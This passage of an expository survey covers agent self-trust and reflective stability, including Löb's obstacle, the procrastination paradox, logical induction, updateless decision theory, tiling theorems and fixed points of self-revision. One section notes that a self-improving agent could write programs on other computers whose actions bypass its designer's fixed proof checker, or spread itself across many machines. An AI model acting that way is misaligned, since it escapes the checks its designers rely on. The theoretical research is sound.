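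*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* presents a version without this defect, which Fallenstein found with Paul Christiano. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, and all of them are sound if ZFC is consistent. This is enough for a goal that a single event would violate, such as "the greenhouse never freezes". Suppose the successor proves that the greenhouse will never freeze, but it freezes one night. If a computer could simulate the greenhouse, a finite calculation would show that it froze, and the successor's theory could prove this too. The theory would then be inconsistent, but the parent has proved that it is consistent. So the parent can believe the successor about this goal. It can't use the same argument for "someone will eventually water the plants", because no finite calculation shows that nobody ever will.

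Fallenstein and Soares extended this method to agents that compare plans by their total reward and give later rewards less weight. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1, and the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. A plan with a weighted total of ½ after three days can't finish above ⅝, so it is worse than any plan that has already reached ¾. A finite calculation can disprove any false claim that one plan is at least as good as another, so a parent can trust its successor about such claims.

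Each theory in the sequence is still weaker than the one before it, since the earlier theory proves that the later one is consistent and the later one can't prove this about itself. But Fallenstein shows that, from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, lets the parent and successor use the same theory. It adds to the theory a symbol k for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if k is positive, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k − 1. Suppose the successor proves that an action will keep the greenhouse above freezing for k days. The parent can conclude that, if k is positive, the action will do so for k − 1 days. This is enough for a parent that looks k days ahead, because its successor starts a day later.

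The theory can't prove that k is positive, because it would then prove its own consistency. From outside, we can see that k could be as large as we like. It is less clear what k would mean to the agent, or what it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's solution replaces truth with a weaker standard. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver's system contains the principle "if A, then A is assertible" but leaves out the reverse, "if A is assertible, then A". The system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible, without running into Löb's theorem.

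Weaver then adds a rule that if a sentence permits an agent to do something, so does the statement that the sentence is assertible. When the assistant reports that such a sentence is provable, the machine can prove that the sentence is assertible, and the rule now allows it to act.

Weaver's system proves that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is false. In ordinary logic, it would follow that the sentence is assertible, and then that a contradiction is assertible. This doesn't follow in Weaver's system because it uses *intuitionistic* logic, in which disproving a denial does not establish the thing denied. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) later combined assertibility with a notion of truth that sentences can apply to themselves, and proved the resulting system consistent.

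The drawback is that the agent never proves that its conclusions are true. It acts on assertible conclusions because its designer decided that they are good enough to act on. This seems reasonable for a designer who already trusts the theory.

Successors that act for themselves are a harder case, because the parent has to vouch for every judgment they might make. Weaver's solution allows several layers of assertibility, such as "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". The parent needs one more layer than its successor, which needs one more than its own successor, and so on forever. The number of layers therefore has to keep decreasing, which ordinary whole numbers can't do forever. But a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms about these numbers, and any finite set of them can be satisfied, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver calls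 this solution nonstandard and suspects that the problem has no standard solution unless it is fundamentally changed.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too readily can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in the same situation tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so there is no harm in waiting today. If it reasons this way every day, nobody ever presses the button.

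The agent has used the trust step by assuming that anything it proves tomorrow will be true. An agent that uses ZFC can't make this assumption, so it has to press the button today. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the obstacle as the reason ZFC avoids the paradox, and warn that a good solution must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox also shows why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequence of theories had to be unsound. Suppose the agent on day n uses the theory Tₙ. Each agent can prove that even if it waits, a later agent will press the button, so they all wait. Their conclusion is false, but it never leads to a contradiction, because an unpressed button on any given day doesn't rule out a later press.

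The other chains avoid this. An agent that starts with T₇ and moves down can wait at most seven days, because once it reaches T₀, it has nobody it can trust and must press the button. In Fallenstein's sound version, the agents can't trust one another's claims that someone will eventually press the button, because no single event could disprove such a claim.

Readers of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox matters. One pointed out that the agent's reasoning has no base case. If someone has to press the button by Friday, then Friday's agent can't wait, and the earlier agents can safely rely on it. Another doubted that endless postponement could happen in real life. The best reply was that a person can see at once that waiting every day will leave the button unpressed, so a formal model of reasoning that doesn't capture this is incomplete.

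Another remedy is to make the agent care when the button gets pressed. If pressing it today is worth 1 and pressing it tomorrow is worth ½, the agent will press it today. But this changes the agent's goal, perhaps in a way we don't want. Someone replying in the same discussion asks whether a wonderful civilization that lasts for some fixed time and then dies would be almost as good as one that continues indefinitely.

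The post shows that the paradox does not depend on proofs. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each day's agent must press the button unless the oracle is certain that a later agent will. Suppose that on some day the oracle is less than certain that anyone will press the button from then on. It is then also less than certain about the days after that, so that day's agent must press the button. But then the oracle is certain that someone will press it, which is a contradiction.

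So the oracle must answer with certainty every day that someone will press the button. But the argument doesn't require anyone to press it, and the oracle's answers remain consistent with one another even if every agent waits.

### Which kinds of self-approval survive

Suppose the menu contains consistent theories of the usual kind, and an agent using T permits a successor's theory only if T proves the trust step for every action open to that successor. Then T is not in R(T), and so is not a fixed point, unless T already proves that each of those actions would serve the goal. On the descending chain, an agent using T₇ permits T₆ and everything below it, while an agent using T₀ permits nothing on the chain.

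Sally the satisficer rejected her own procedure because she expected it to do worse than another. An agent using T fails to approve T only because it can't prove that T is sound, and its rule forbids whatever it can't prove safe. A more lenient rule, which permitted any successor the agent couldn't prove *unsafe*, might let the agent approve T. But it would also permit many dangerous successors that the agent didn't understand well enough to rule out.

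Weaver shows that a more modest kind of self-trust is impossible too. A theory can prove that it can prove a claim for each whole number separately, yet be unable to prove the claim for all numbers at once. Take the claim that n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. If n is not such a code number, the theory can prove this by calculation. If n is one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. So the theory can prove that it can prove the claim for each n. If it could then prove the claim for all n, it would prove its own consistency.

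An agent can still accept a particular conclusion from its successor by checking the proof. It can also trust its own theory subject to a condition it can't verify, such as "k is positive", or by the weaker standard of assertibility.

Fallenstein's result is the most useful for understanding reflective stability, because no agent in the line approves its own theory, yet each can approve a successor that will never let the greenhouse freeze. A property can therefore pass from each agent to its successor forever without any theory approving itself, and this may be all that matters to someone who cares about the greenhouse.

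### Leaving one level fixed

A designer might avoid the problem by making the proof checker and its theory T unmodifiable. The agent could rewrite anything else, and every action would still have to pass the checker. The designer's trust in T would be enough, and the agent would never have to prove that T is sound. Weaver similarly suggests that the agent could let its successor think but not act, or that the designer could restrict which parts of its own code the agent may rewrite.

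This works well for many improvements. To replace a slow sorting routine, an agent only has to prove that the new one returns the same lists, not anything about T as a whole. The obstacle would hardly matter if it concerned only changes like this.

But an agent in the physical world can build things outside its own code, such as a program on another computer whose actions would not pass through the original checker. The checker would treat writing this program like any other action and require a proof that it served the goal. If the new program chooses its own actions by proof, the agent needs the trust step again. Fallenstein and Soares note that a self-improving agent may eventually want to spread itself over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. A designer could forbid this, but would lose whatever the agent might have gained from it.

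The designer could instead add a rule that permits any successor with an identical checker. This seems safe for the greenhouse if every agent must also prove that its own actions won't let the greenhouse freeze before the next agent takes over. But the rule would also permit the agent with the button to wait, because waiting leaves an agent with an identical checker in charge tomorrow.

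## Self-trust in agents that act on probabilities

An agent that acts only on proofs has to establish that whatever its successor proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. An agent that acts on probabilities needs only a weaker kind of trust. Suppose a gardener expects her successor to be 95 percent confident that it is safe to open the greenhouse windows. She has to conclude only that it is about 95 percent likely to be safe, not that it is safe.

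### How probabilities loosen the obstacle

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem is that a theory can prove the trust step "if P is provable, then P" only when it also proves P. The probabilistic version replaces "P is provable" with "I give P a probability of at least 99 percent".

A reasoner can prove the new trust step even for a sentence it knows to be false, such as "0 = 1". It can prove that 0 does not equal 1, so it gives that fact a probability close to 1. If it also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can work out that it gives "0 = 1" a probability close to 0. It can then prove "if I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least 99 percent, then 0 = 1", because in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Gödel's theorem, however, prevents a consistent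 theory from proving the ordinary trust step for "0 = 1".

Löb's argument fails for a reasoner that uses probabilities because the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities is not quite exact. The argument requires a theory to be able to confirm its own proofs with no margin of error. But a reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.99 may be certain only that the probability is above 0.989, or above 0.9899, and so on for any bound below 0.99.

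Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport point out that Armstrong did not go on to show that a probabilistic agent would keep its own way of deciding. To reason about whether it would, an agent needs sensible probabilities about its own probabilities.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in 2013 that such probabilities exist. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that they were looking for a way around a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which shows that no expressive language can contain a predicate for its own true sentences. Such a predicate would let us write the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it is not true. One response is to discuss each language's truths only in a higher language. Another is to class some sentences as neither true nor false,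 but this leaves many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxes. Christiano and his coauthors instead gave the language a symbol for a reasoner's probabilities.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the requirements for the reasoner's probabilities. They must be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability. For example, the reasoner must give every contradiction a probability of 0. We might also want the reasoner to know its own probabilities exactly, so that it is certain that a probability lies between two bounds if and only if it does.

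No reasoner can meet that second demand. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1". If the reasoner's probability for G is below 1, it must be certain of this, so it is certain of G and its probability for G is 1, which is a contradiction. If its probability for G is 1, it is certain that this probability is below 1, which is false.

Christiano and his coauthors therefore dropped the "only when". Their reasoner is certain of every true claim that one of its probabilities lies strictly between two given fractions, but it may also be certain of a false claim of this kind if the error is smaller than any positive fraction. For example, it gives G a probability of 1 but is certain that this probability is below 1 and above 0.9999, 0.99999 and so on.

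The same small uncertainty about its own probabilities lets the reasoner handle other paradoxical sentences. Let H be the sentence "my probability for H is below 0.3". If the reasoner gave H any probability below 0.3, such as 0.2, it would be certain that the probability was below 0.3, and so certain that H was true. If it gave H a probability above 0.3, such as 0.5, it would be certain that H was false. Its probability for H must therefore be exactly 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is below 0.3.

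To prove that such a reasoner can exist, Christiano and his coauthors matched each coherent set of probabilities with all the coherent sets that describe it accurately in this sense. A set that is one of its own matches describes itself accurately. This has the same form as weak self-approval, where e belongs to R(e). Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such set exists.

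The proof gives no way to compute these probabilities, and Demski and coauthors regard the theory as computationally infeasible. The reasoner also can't be certain of the general claim that it describes itself accurately, because a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later showed something stronger, that a coherent reasoner of this kind can't give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and that the reflection principle holds from its own point of view.

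An agent can know its own probabilities without trusting them. An astrologer, for example, may know exactly how confident he is in each of his predictions even if they are worthless. The theory also describes a reasoner at a single moment, whereas a successor will have had more time to think.

### A market that trusts its later prices

Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for learning by thinking longer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of mathematics, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a person who hasn't done the calculation can't be that sure.

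Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of *logical induction*, first published in 2016, treats a reasoner as a market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the stock. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. Traders are fairly fast programs that look at each day's prices and place orders. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. They proved that a computer can calculate prices that meet this condition.

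The condition is powerful because a trader could profit from any pattern that the prices persistently failed to reflect. If the market kept charging 20 cents for sentences such as "the trillionth digit of π is a 7", a trader could sell one after another and pay out on only about a tenth of them. The price of such sentences therefore approaches 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. The market also sells stocks in sentences about its own prices, so traders can profit from mistakes about those too.

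Two results concern what the reasoner expects of its future self. The first is that the probability it assigns to a sentence today comes to match the probability it expects to assign on a later day, so it does not keep expecting to change its mind in a known direction. This is weaker than trusting its later self. Suppose the reasoner gives a conjecture a 50 percent chance of being true and expects to end up at either 90 or 10 percent, with equal probability. The average is 50 percent, as it should be, but the reasoner might still believe that the conjecture is probably false if it ends up at 90 percent and probably true if it ends up at 10.

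The second result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, rules this out. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) ≥ p.

A logical inductor trusts its own later judgment. Supposing that it will later give a sentence a probability of more than 95 percent, the probability it assigns to that sentence is at least about 95 percent. This holds even if it currently considers the sentence unlikely.

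The reasoner still makes a sensible exception for paradoxical sentences, such as "my price for this sentence on day 100 will be below 50 cents". If today's reasoner learns that the price on day 100 will be exactly 50 cents, it knows the sentence is false, so it shouldn't defer to that price. If it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it can't tell whether the price will be below 50 cents, and it does defer. The theorem allows for both cases by using a gradual cutoff at p instead of a sharp one.

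These results describe the long run. They cover infinite sequences of sentences, with errors that shrink toward zero, so they don't limit the error for a particular sentence on a particular day, and early prices can be almost anything.

Trust in beliefs also doesn't guarantee trust in choices. Pettigrew's investor, for example, trusted her later beliefs about the company but not her later choice of stock.

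### Choosing as you would have committed to choose

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study trust in choices. They call an agent at the time of a single decision an *agent-moment*. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Whether it does depends on which modifications are available, as with the menu of procedures. The two agent-moments can belong to different agents, so the definition also covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system's choices, and an AI system that leaves people free to correct it.

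Many decision theories fail this test because learning something changes what the agent wants to do. In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor of the agent tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an agent that follows causal decision theory refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, the same agent would therefore want to modify itself so that it pays on heads.

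*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would be in. It calculates expected utility with its original probabilities, or *prior*, even after making an observation. After seeing heads, it still gives the tails case a probability of one half, so it pays the $10.

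Updateless decision theory (UDT) has two versions. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and chooses the response with the highest expected utility. UDT 1.1 chooses a *policy*, which is a list with a response for each observation the agent might make.

Dai introduced the second version in 2010 because an agent using the first can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and coauthors, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent remembers the rules throughout: it gets $10 if it presses green twice, $5 if it presses red twice and nothing otherwise.

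UDT 1.1 compares the policies and picks green in both rounds, for $10. UDT 1.0 decides on one press at a time and is uncertain about the other. If it thinks that its other self will press red with probability q, then red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is better when

5q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q > 2/3.

At q = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent that believes this in both rounds will press red twice and get $5, so its pessimism about itself turns out to be correct.

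The trap exists only because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If they looked the same, a single response would determine both presses, so UDT 1.0 would compare $10 with $5 and choose green.

The pessimistic agent does not trust its other self. Suppose the first round has a third option, which is to press green and also force itself to press green in the second round. The agent values this option at $10 and pressing red at $4, so it would choose to modify itself.

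### The first two theorems

Demski and coauthors treat a *self-modifying action* as one that forces the agent to give certain responses to certain observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot can pretend to solder its own circuits instead of soldering them. We can turn any self-modifying policy into an ordinary one with the same outward behavior by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writing the forced responses into the policy.

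The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. In a fair world, an agent can lose utility for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for running on a particular kind of chip. The Alphabetical Box is unfair in this sense. Any theorem of this type needs a similar assumption, because a world could otherwise penalize agents for not modifying themselves.

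Every self-modifying policy has the same outward behavior as some ordinary policy, and by fairness the two are worth the same. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to all the ordinary ones.

This is only weak self-approval. The agent is indifferent between the twins, so it might still modify itself, though not in a way that makes things worse by its own standards. The other two theorems have the same limitation.

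Demski and coauthors find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, so there are no separate decisions, and the agent at one moment never has to trust itself at another. Capable agents can't plan this way because they need to do new thinking in new situations. The result therefore doesn't address the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to approve its successor without foreseeing its choices.

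The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which does make separate decisions. The theorem assumes policy fairness and *policy coordination*. Policy coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each response in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's actual response when the agent judges it alone. The pessimistic button presser violates this assumption because pressing green twice is worth $10 and pressing red twice is worth $5, but green alone looks worse than red.

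Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent strictly preferred some self-modifying action. Fairness implies that the ordinary twin of its actual policy is just as good overall. Coordination then implies that the twin's response to the current observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the strict preference.

The agent's self-trust here comes almost entirely from the coordination assumption, which is that the agent regards its own decisions as good. The paper calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". A better theorem would derive the trust from what the agent knows about how it makes decisions.

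### The third theorem

The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0. It assumes *limited self-modification*, which means that a self-modifying action can force only one response, to one other observation, and that response can't itself be a self-modification.

Suppose a chess-playing robot has a morning to prepare for a game in which it may reach a certain position. It could solder its circuits so that it will castle in that position, or it could study, or pretend to solder. If it doesn't rewire itself, it will choose its move when the position arises. The value of each plan is the robot's chance of winning if it follows that plan. Suppose that rewiring itself to castle has a value of 0.50. The proof is as follows.

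1. *Fine-grained fairness* is the assumption that rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the robot will castle anyway. So pretending, given castling, is also worth 0.50.
2. Pretending is one of the robot's ordinary actions. The best ordinary action, given castling, must be worth at least as much. Say that it is studying, at 0.55.
3. Castling is only one possible reply. The best combination of an ordinary action now and a reply later must again be worth at least as much. Say that it is studying and then sacrificing a knight, at 0.70.
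4. The robot may not know which reply belongs to the best combination. *Faith in joint argmax* is the assumption that it nevertheless expects at least 0.70 from its best ordinary action, given that it will later play whichever reply that is. (An argmax is the option that gives the highest value.)
5. *Action coordination* is the assumption that the robot is certain that this reply is also the one it would pick by judging each reply separately, as UDT 1.0 does. It therefore expects at least 0.70 given that it will choose its reply by UDT 1.0.
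6. *Knowledge of decision procedure* is the assumption that the robot is certain it will choose its reply by UDT 1.0. This condition adds nothing to what it already believes, so its best ordinary action is worth at least 0.70.

The value never falls from one step to the next, whatever the numbers are. The best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring, so the robot has no reason to rewire itself.

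The robot reasons about how it will choose its reply, as the Vingean principle requires, and never has to predict that it will sacrifice the knight. Action coordination is a weaker assumption than the one in an earlier version of the theorem. The earlier version assumed that learning about one choice could never change which option is best in another. The buttons example always violates that assumption, because an agent that learns its other self has pressed red should press red too. Action coordination excludes only agents that are pessimistic enough to choose red on their own.

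Faith in joint argmax is harder to accept. In the example, the robot has to expect at least a 0.70 chance of winning from the best reply before it has worked out what that reply is. Demski and coauthors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle, because the agent must estimate its chances as highly as if it had already found the move.

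A real player often has no such estimate. The robot might fear that it will overlook the sacrifice during the game, and expect only a 0.45 chance of winning if it waits until then to choose its reply. Rewiring itself in advance to castle, which gives it a 0.50 chance, would then look better. This may be a sensible precaution, but it means the robot does not trust its later self.

The theorem also requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's theory could make sense of these, but an agent could not compute it. The limit on self-modification is severe too. Demski and coauthors think they can relax it considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences.

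### Agents that are still thinking

Logical induction fits badly with UDT, although it might seem to offer what is missing because it describes a reasoner that learns about its own calculations. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to under its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities are nearly arbitrary. It would be odd for an agent that has thought for years to defer to its first guesses.

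Demski and coauthors suggest a solution based on a variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. In one version, the being asks only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. UDT 1.1 uses the evidence and pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If all ten of ten practice tosses land heads, the chance of heads is 11/12. Being willing to pay then has an expected value of 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, a loss of about 83 cents, so the agent refuses.

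In the other version, the being considers what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses. The being is more likely to pay the more of these series would have led the agent to pay. The agent then does best to ignore the practice tosses and pay as if the coin were fair. So an updateless agent still uses what it has learned unless it has a reason not to. Demski and coauthors would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that its poor early guesses do little harm.

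Demski and coauthors do not yet have a theorem of this kind. One difficulty is that UDT chooses responses to observations, and it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind by thinking. They propose to treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. But a description of all tomorrow's probabilities is far too long for a logical inductor to assign it a probability today. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, which let us treat each day's change of belief as ordinary learning from evidence. The rules still permit an agent to be certain that its beliefs will not change, so Demski and coauthors consider them incomplete.

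### Learning how good one's choices are

The unsigned research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) replaces the robot's foreknowledge with experience. It appears on the website of Ed, a researcher and mathematics PhD student.

The note first allows faith in joint argmax to fail by a limited amount. In the chess example, the robot expected 0.45 where the assumption required 0.70, a shortfall of 0.25. The proof uses the assumption only once, and no other step magnifies the error. So if the shortfall is at most 0.25, no rewiring can look more than 0.25 better than the best ordinary action. Rewiring to castle looked 0.05 better, which is within this limit.

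The note then considers an agent that faces its decision repeatedly and tracks the rewards. Under a model of learning that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023, the agent's average shortfall over all rounds so far approaches zero. The proof also allows small errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure, which average out to zero too. The agent needs to be accurate only about the rewards and comparisons that bear on its decision, not about the rest of mathematics.

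An agent whose average error approaches zero can still keep making errors forever. Suppose it makes an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no errors in between. Its average error is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. An agent could likewise keep preferring to rewire itself in rare rounds, and if the rewiring is permanent, one such round may be enough to matter.

The proof still assumes limited self-modification and fairness, and it also requires a suitable situation. It works if one ordinary action is best whatever the agent does elsewhere, and if the agent's choice here carries no information about its choices elsewhere. When the choices are linked, the note's condition is instead that the action the agent actually takes is the best ordinary response to anything it might do elsewhere. The agent can check this condition itself, but the situations that satisfy it may not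 include the one with the best overall result. The buttons don't satisfy it, because the best color to press is whichever one matches the other press.

An agent can avoid both conditions by committing to explore. It must try every combination of ordinary action and later response infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds, so that the average loss from exploring approaches zero. With the buttons, such an agent would eventually press green twice and discover that this pays $10. It can also find out what a self-modification would be worth without carrying it out, because by fairness the robot only has to pretend to solder and then castle anyway.

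Exploration works only if each combination keeps the same average reward over time, and it doesn't help an agent that will decide only once. The results also assume that the agent and its modified self share one system of probabilities. A successor that formed its own probabilities might value the same options differently. The note leaves this case open but suggests building on a later manuscript by Demski, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025). An agent might tell its successor which comparisons it has to get right, without predicting what the successor will choose.

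## Whether self-revision comes to rest

An agent that rejects its own procedure has a reason to switch to another, but it may then reject that one too. Suppose a company's scheduling software can install any of three programs as its replacement. Program A rates programs by speed, and B is the fastest. B rates them by accuracy, and C is the most accurate. C rates them by cost, and A is the cheapest. So A installs B, B installs C, C installs A, and the software never settles. Yudkowsky's joke about three approaches to ethics, each of which recommends another, has the same structure.

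If the menu of procedures is finite and each procedure picks exactly one replacement, an agent that keeps revising must eventually run out of new procedures and return to one it has already used. From then on the sequence repeats, so the agent ends up either at a fixed point or in a cycle, and a finite menu alone doesn't guarantee a fixed point.

An agent may also fail to reach a fixed point that exists. Suppose we add a program D that rates programs by how closely they resemble D, so that it always picks itself. Software that starts with A still cycles through the same programs as before and never reaches D. If the menu contained billions of programs, an agent with limited computing power might be unable to find the ones that pick themselves, because it would not have time to work out what each program would choose.

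Looking ahead doesn't always break the cycle. Suppose software running A prefers B to A and A to C. Likewise, B prefers C to B and B to A, and C prefers A to C and C to B. Each program should then install the next one only if it expects that one to stay in place. If A is going to stay, C should install A. B can foresee this, so B should stay. But then A should install B after all. If we instead assume that A will install B, the same reasoning implies that A should stay. No set of predictions about the three programs is consistent. The software could escape the cycle by installing a locked version of B that can't replace itself, but this wouldn't be a fixed point, because B would still prefer C.

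### Conditions that guarantee a fixed point

The software cycles through the three programs because each applies a different standard. If they all rated programs by speed, every replacement would be faster than the one before, so the software could never return to a program it had already used. With finitely many programs to choose from, it would eventually stop at a fixed point, wherever it started. The same is true when the programs use different standards, as long as every revision raises some single score, such as the company's profit.

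When an agent has infinitely many options, there may always be a better one. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her, but she will lose 10 if she takes infinitely many. A plan to take only the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so no such plan is best, because taking one more piece is always better. But if she always takes one more, she will take every piece, which is worth 1 − 10 = −9. When no option is best, Meacham lets an agent settle for one that comes extremely close to the upper limit. Eve could then stop after a hundred pieces, much as a satisficer would.

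A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer shows that, for many infinite menus, at least one procedure picks itself. The menu must be bounded, include its own edges and be *convex*, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Each procedure must pick one replacement, and that replacement must vary continuously with the procedure, without jumps.

Suppose an agent can set its caution anywhere from 0 to 1, and at setting e it judges the best setting to be 0.3 + 0.5e. At 0 it wants 0.3, which is more caution than it has, and at 1 it wants 0.8, which is less. So at some setting in between, it must want exactly the caution it has. That setting is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

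If the agent's preferred setting can jump as its current setting changes, there may be no setting it would choose to keep. Suppose the agent wants 0.8 whenever its setting is below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. It then alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. There may also be no such setting if the set of options isn't convex. Suppose an agent has to choose the hour at which it does its planning and, whatever the hour, thinks that six hours later would be better. Its preferred hour changes continuously with its current one, but the hours of the day form a circle, which isn't convex, and there is no hour the agent would choose to keep.

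Kakutani's theorem, which Christiano and his coauthors used to find probabilities that describe themselves, extends Brouwer's theorem to agents that permit several replacements. The set of replacements that each setting permits must be convex and nonempty. Approval must also carry over to limits, so if settings closer and closer to 0.5 all permit 0.8, then 0.5 must permit it too. Suppose the agent that jumps permits everything from 0.2 to 0.8 when its setting is exactly 0.5. Then 0.5 permits itself, which makes it a fixed point. If 0.5 permitted only 0.2 and 0.8, the set would not be convex and there would be no fixed point.

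An agent can sometimes make its set of options convex by choosing at random. Suppose the scheduling software picks its program by lottery each morning, and each evening every program's tickets pass to the program it prefers. If each of the three programs has a third of the tickets, the lottery stays the same from day to day. This is a weak kind of approval, since whichever program wins still prefers another. And if A starts with all the tickets, the software cycles through the three programs as before and never reaches the even lottery.

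Whether revision reaches a fixed point also depends on how the agent revises. The agent that wants 0.3 + 0.5e halves its distance from 0.6 with each revision, so it converges to 0.6 from any starting point. An agent that wants 1 − e has a fixed point at 0.5, but if it starts at 0.2, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. If it moved only halfway toward the setting it wanted, it would reach 0.5 in one step. As with the self-describing probabilities, an agent can know that a fixed point exists without knowing where it is or whether its revisions will lead there.

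### A decision that undermines itself

Sometimes an agent goes back and forth over a single decision. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, analyzes an example that Andy Egan offered as a problem for causal decision theory. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also makes people more likely to shoot, so 70 percent of those who have it shoot, compared with 10 percent of everyone else.

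With a 30 percent chance of having the lesion, the assassin values shooting at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But deciding to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion, which raises the chance to 75 percent and lowers the value of shooting to −5. If she decides not to shoot, the chance falls to 12.5 percent and shooting is worth 7.5, so either decision gives her a reason to change her mind.

In game theory, under the usual assumptions, players can always find a stable choice by randomizing. Joyce argues that randomizing doesn't give the assassin a stable choice. Deciding to toss a coin gives her no evidence about the lesion, so she still values shooting at 4, while the coin toss is worth only 2.

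Gradual deliberation does work. In a model that Joyce takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the assassin starts with some probability of shooting, raises it while shooting looks better than her current mix of inclinations, and lowers it while shooting looks worse. She comes to rest when the chance of the lesion is 50 percent, because shooting is then worth 0, the same as not shooting. If she still believes that 70 percent of people with the lesion shoot and 10 percent of others do, her probability of shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If she instead holds fixed how strongly each decision indicates the lesion, it is 0.6. Joyce leans toward 0.4 but admits having no principled argument for it.

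So her deliberation comes to rest in a state of mind that doesn't settle what she will do. On Joyce's view, once she is in this state she may rationally do either.

### Causal decision theory builds its replacement

According to Meacham, Skyrms had already proposed in 1982 that we treat the choice of a decision rule as a decision problem, much as Pettigrew's meta-decision does. People sometimes want a different rule for ordinary reasons. An alcoholic may expect to give in to temptation at a bar, and someone who knows how a coin landed may expect to forget. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only agents who learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same utilities and expect to follow their rule. Causal decision theory can fail to recommend itself even for these agents.

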